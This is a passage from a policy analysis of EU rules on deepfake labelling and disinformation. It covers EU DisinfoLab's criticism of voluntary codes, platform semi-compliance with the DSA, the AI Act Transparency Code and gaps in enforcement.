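The private users are not deployers, since they only shared a video that someone else had made. The Commission considered a stricter rule for people who make deepfakes themselves. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act* reported that the draft guidelines denied the personal-use exception to deepfakes that individuals made public. The final guidelines allow the exception in that case.

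Platforms that look for marks will find none, and the absence of a mark does not show that the video is genuine. A very large platform would need fact-checkers, forensic tools or signs of coordinated posting to notice that something was wrong. On a smaller platform, if the video is legal and only private users spread it, nobody there has a duty to label it or to reduce the risk.

This is the loophole that Miguel warned about, and better labelling of marked content would not close it. Requiring everyone who reposts an AI-generated video to label it would not close it either, because ordinary users would have to recognise fakes that software misses. Platforms can act against the operation's accounts without knowing how it made the video, but many people may already have copied the video by then.

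## Voluntary codes and enforcement

The EU has often turned to voluntary codes to fill gaps of this kind in the law. The best known is the Disinformation Code, which platforms, advertisers, fact-checkers and others agreed in 2018 and strengthened in 2022. EU DisinfoLab has not signed it and now doubts that it does much good.

### Why it stayed out of the Disinformation Code

The organisation was friendlier to the Code at first. In a submission to the European Commission, EU DisinfoLab (2021) called it a "necessary, but transitional" tool that could fill the gap while the EU had no rules on disinformation. When 34 organisations signed the stronger version, EU DisinfoLab (2022) congratulated them but decided not to join "for now".

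EU DisinfoLab did not sign the Code, mainly because it lacked the staff and money to take the commitments as seriously as it thought signatories should. Signatories also had to accept non-disclosure agreements, which might have stopped it from criticising the Code in public. It offered to help as an outside expert instead.

EU DisinfoLab also had doubts about the code's text, which let signatories choose their own commitments. It expected this to leave "gaping holes". The appeals process covered content that platforms had wrongly restricted, but not disinformation they had wrongly left up. Telegram and several other services that spread a lot of disinformation had not joined.

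EU DisinfoLab's current position is harsher. On its advocacy page, it argues that the Code adds little to platforms' legal obligations, takes up a lot of civil society's time and gives platforms "reputational cover". In a July post, EU DisinfoLab (2026) objected that the Code has no sanctions and no definition of success. Platforms report how many posts they labelled or deleted, but stopping ten harmful incidents is much less impressive if there would otherwise have been a hundred. The organisation would rather know whether those who spread disinformation are losing reach, revenue and influence.

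This is less of a reversal than it seems. If the Code was an interim measure until legislation was in place, it is less necessary now that the DSA applies.

Later evidence supports some of the criticisms. Platforms cut the number of measures they had committed to by 31% between 2022 and 2025, according to figures from the research group Democracy Reporting International cited in *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Jahangir, 2025). Google and Microsoft withdrew from all the fact-checking measures. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers, reviewed the platforms' compliance and found that Google gave large reach figures for its fact-checking panels but no meaningful data on how users behaved after seeing them (Euronews, 2025). TikTok was the only platform to pass the review on giving researchers access to data.

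### The case for the Code

Supporters say the Code makes a vague law easier to enforce. The DSA requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks but does not specify what this means for disinformation. Stanislav Matejka of the European Platform of Regulatory Authorities told Jahangir that the Code provides concrete measures, which the Commission can use as a benchmark.

The Commission and the board of national DSA regulators recognised the Code as a formal code of conduct under the DSA in February 2025, with effect from July. Independent auditors must now check whether very large platforms keep their commitments. Platforms that don't sign must still show that they are taking equivalent measures. Stephan Mündges of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network gave the example that if Meta replaced its European fact-checkers with user-written Community Notes, it would have to demonstrate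 that the notes work.

This is a good argument, and EU DisinfoLab accepted part of it in 2022, when it called the audits "promising". But audits can't hold platforms to commitments they have dropped. EFCSN, the fact-checkers' network, supports the Code, but in *Platforms recognize that disinformation is a big systemic risk* it complains of an "à la carte approach" and says the Code's value depends on signatories carrying out every commitment relevant to their services.

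It is too early to tell how much difference the new status has made. The first full set of reports under it covers only the second half of 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports*.

### "Malicious semi-compliance"

Binding rules can also be hard to enforce. Ašmane and McNamee (2025), both of EU DisinfoLab, describe a pattern they call "malicious semi-compliance", in which a platform does enough to appear to obey the DSA and leaves regulators and NGOs to prove that it does not.

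EU DisinfoLab's best example is Instagram's feed. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling the user. Instagram had such a feed, but on Android users had to go through several menus to find it and lost access to direct messages while using it. The app also went back to the personalised feed every time they opened it. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and a court found that the company had broken the law. Facebook's auditors had found no problem with making users repeat their choice each time, which is a bad sign for a voluntary code that relies on the same kind of audit.

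Ašmane and McNamee also discuss the tools for reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission preliminarily found that these tools make users go through unnecessary steps. If users report a crime as a breach of the platform's terms, the platform can delete the post without acknowledging that it hosted anything illegal.

The third case is political advertising. Google and Meta stopped accepting political adverts in the EU rather than comply with a transparency regulation that applied from October 2025, but political messages continued to appear in other adverts. The Hungarian National Resistance Movement, for example, reportedly promoted AI-generated political videos in the style of the game Minecraft. Meta's public archive showed that the videos were paid adverts but not how much was spent on them, because Meta did not classify them as political. Article 50 would probably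 not have required a deepfake label either, since few people would mistake a Minecraft animation for real footage.

"Malicious" is a strong word for some of this. Meta told members of the European Parliament that the regulation's definition of a political advert was ambiguous and that the extra consent requests could confuse users. A company may reasonably stop offering a service when the rule covering it is unclear. The Instagram example is harder to excuse, because Meta chose the design.

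All of these examples involve binding law, so they don't show that legislation changes platforms' behaviour more than a voluntary code does. Unlike a code, legislation makes it possible to go to court, as Bits of Freedom did, though few NGOs can afford it. Ašmane and McNamee conclude that breaking the rules must cost more than following them. The Commission has fined X €120 million under the DSA, but it is still unclear whether fines work. According to EU DisinfoLab, a member of the Parliament asked the digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, in June 2026 whether fines had changed companies' behaviour, and she did not answer.

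### How the Transparency Code came about

Unlike the Disinformation Code, the Transparency Code explains how to meet a specific legal duty, the marking and labelling required by Article 50. The Commission's AI Office organised the work, and independent experts wrote the text. They could draw on 187 written submissions from a public consultation, according to the first draft, the European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025).

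One working group dealt with marking by providers and another with labelling by deployers. The European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025) records that participants at their first workshops, in November 2025, worried that too many labels would tire people out. The first draft followed in December and the second on 5 March 2026. According to CADE's *EU AI transparency code enters final drafting stage*, industry representatives objected to the compliance burden, questioned what was technically feasible, and disagreed significantly with civil society groups and academics. The Commission published the final version on 10 June, less than two months before Article 50 began to apply.

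EU DisinfoLab does not seem to have commented on any draft of the Transparency Code. Neither its advocacy page nor its summaries of its 2026 newsletters mention the code. It may still have contributed, since hundreds of people took part. By contrast, WITNESS, the human rights group that later tested companies' detection tools, was open about its role. It belonged to a working group and publicly called for stronger transparency standards.

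The Code is voluntary, and not signing it doesn't break the law. But the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate, so signatories can rely on it in every member state to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign must document how their own methods meet the requirements. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that they may also have to compare these methods with the Code's and answer more requests for information.

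About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, roughly half of them small and new companies. The European Commission has since listed 95 signatories for the providers' section and 192 for the deployers' section, and some organisations are in both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the providers' section. Neither xAI nor Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, is on the list.

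The signatories to the deployers' section are a stranger mix, including Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites. The list includes no recognisable political parties, although they are among the likelier deployers of political deepfakes.

Meta signed with reservations. It warned that a growing number of different labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*.

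### Do the same objections apply?

EU DisinfoLab's published criticism of voluntary codes is about the Disinformation Code. The table shows the main differences between the two.

| | Disinformation Code | Transparency Code |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty behind it | Very large platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks | Providers must mark AI content; deployers must label some of it |
| Choice of commitments | Signatories choose | Signatories accept a whole section |
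| Companies that don't sign | Very large platforms must show equivalent measures | Must show that they comply by other means |
| Main checks | Independent auditors and the Commission | National authorities |

The complaint that a code adds little to the law is much weaker for the Transparency Code. Article 50 requires marks to be "effective" and "robust", and a company needs something like the Code to know what that means in practice. The Code also avoids the "gaping holes" because signatories can't choose which commitments to accept. They can withdraw, but they then lose the legal benefits of signing.

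The Code doesn't ask NGOs to sign it or to sit on its task forces, which are for signatories. But civil society may still spend nearly as much time and money, because outside groups have done much of the public testing of labels and detectors so far.

The worry that a code gives companies cover may be more serious for the Transparency Code. The European Commission says enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code, so a company that faithfully used one of its methods will have a good defence even if the method works badly. But the Code also gives regulators specific promises to check, and companies that break Article 50 risk fines of up to 3% of their turnover.

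EU DisinfoLab's point about measuring success also applies to the Code. The Code's tests of whether a watermark survives cropping or compression are useful, but a watermark can pass them all without reducing the number of people deceived. Measuring that would be a lot to ask of a code on marking and labelling, though the Commission does present the rules as a way to reduce deception.

### Missing watchdogs

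Much of this depends on national regulators. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission can take legal action against states that missed the deadline, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

In *Europe's missing watchdogs*, EU DisinfoLab argues that the AI Act and the DSA both risk "existing only on paper" because a "significant number" of member states lack the national institutions to enforce them.

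Seven weeks after the deadline, 31 civil society organisations complained in EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025) that almost no member state had met its obligations. In March 2026 most were still working out how to enforce the Act, and many were dividing the job among existing regulators, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not named its authority when Article 50 began to apply in August 2026. Danes therefore had no national AI regulator to complain to about unlabelled deepfakes.

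The situation has improved since 2025, but it is hard to say by how much. ADAPT Centre's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* lists 72 bodies with responsibilities under the Act in 30 countries, three of them outside the EU. This count doesn't show how many countries still lack a regulator or whether the existing ones have enough staff and legal powers.

Under the DSA, each country needs a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for online services. Poland, the Czech Republic and France were slow to give theirs the necessary powers, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Online Safety Moonshot Is Losing Altitude*. The Commission has opened infringement proceedings against several governments over this. EU DisinfoLab also faults the Commission for failing to enforce the rule on non-profiled feeds and leaving a Dutch NGO to do so. It has suggested that member states look for ways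 to take the Commission to court.

In Ireland, a working regulator is investigating a problem that Bits of Freedom had to take to court at its own expense. The country's media regulator has opened two investigations into whether Facebook and Instagram make non-profiled feeds too hard to choose, according to Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*.

A central regulator might be quicker than waiting for 27 governments. Koomen and Zenner propose starting with a temporary cooperation forum, replacing it with a Digital Enforcement Agency and eventually making the agency fully independent by changing the EU treaties. But Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reports that national governments and Brussels have both been reluctant to give up powers, and that governments don't want to pay for another EU body. The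 Commission has meanwhile set up its own team to enforce the AI Act, with deepfakes among its targets, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

For now, a company that doesn't sign the Transparency Code may have to satisfy different national authorities separately. EU DisinfoLab wants Article 50 applied "consistently", but this arrangement makes that hard, and harder where a country has no such authority.

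### The Digital Omnibus

EU DisinfoLab describes the Digital Omnibus as deregulation presented as simplification. It objects to weaker oversight of AI and to changes in data rules that would let companies reuse more personal information to train AI without consent and reduce protection for sensitive facts inferred about people. It expects the data changes to make highly personalised disinformation easier to produce.

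The AI and data changes are in separate pieces of legislation, and only the AI changes have become law. In September 2026 the member states were still discussing whether AI companies could use personal data by default on the basis of "legitimate interest".

The AI amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the marking duty for existing systems, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and, from 2 December 2026, banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

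In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission argued that companies faced a heavier burden than expected because technical standards for high-risk systems were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The lack of standards was a fair reason for delay, since companies would otherwise have had to guess what the rules required. Governments had themselves caused the delay in setting up authorities, so that was a weaker reason.

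The amendment only slightly weakened the rules on synthetic content. It delayed the marking requirement by four months, and deployers had to label deepfakes from August as planned. EU DisinfoLab's concern is more justified for high-risk systems, where it wants strong safeguards but companies now have much longer to introduce them. The nudification ban, however, made the Act stricter. It also fits Miguel's argument that labels aren't enough to address every kind of harm, since a fake nude image can humiliate someone even if everybody knows it's fake.

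### ChatGPT and the new election guidelines

EU DisinfoLab has also followed the Commission's attempts to apply the DSA to generative AI. In spring 2026, CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) observed that the DSA covered AI harms on platforms but not standalone chatbots. The Commission partly closed that gap on 31 August by designating ChatGPT as a very large search engine, although OpenAI's new duties start only around the turn of the year. It also designated Reddit and Roblox that day, but none of ChatGPT's competitors.

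EU DisinfoLab called the reply period for November's consultation on the revised election guidelines "unusually short". Like the 2024 version, the revised guidelines are soft law, and a platform can decline to follow them if it manages the risks in another way.

To challenge such a decision, the Commission needs people who can investigate it. In 2022 EU DisinfoLab asked whether the Commission had the resources to monitor the Disinformation Code. In June 2026 the Commission had 189 people working on DSA enforcement. Its target was 270 by the end of the year, but it has moved that deadline to the end of 2027.
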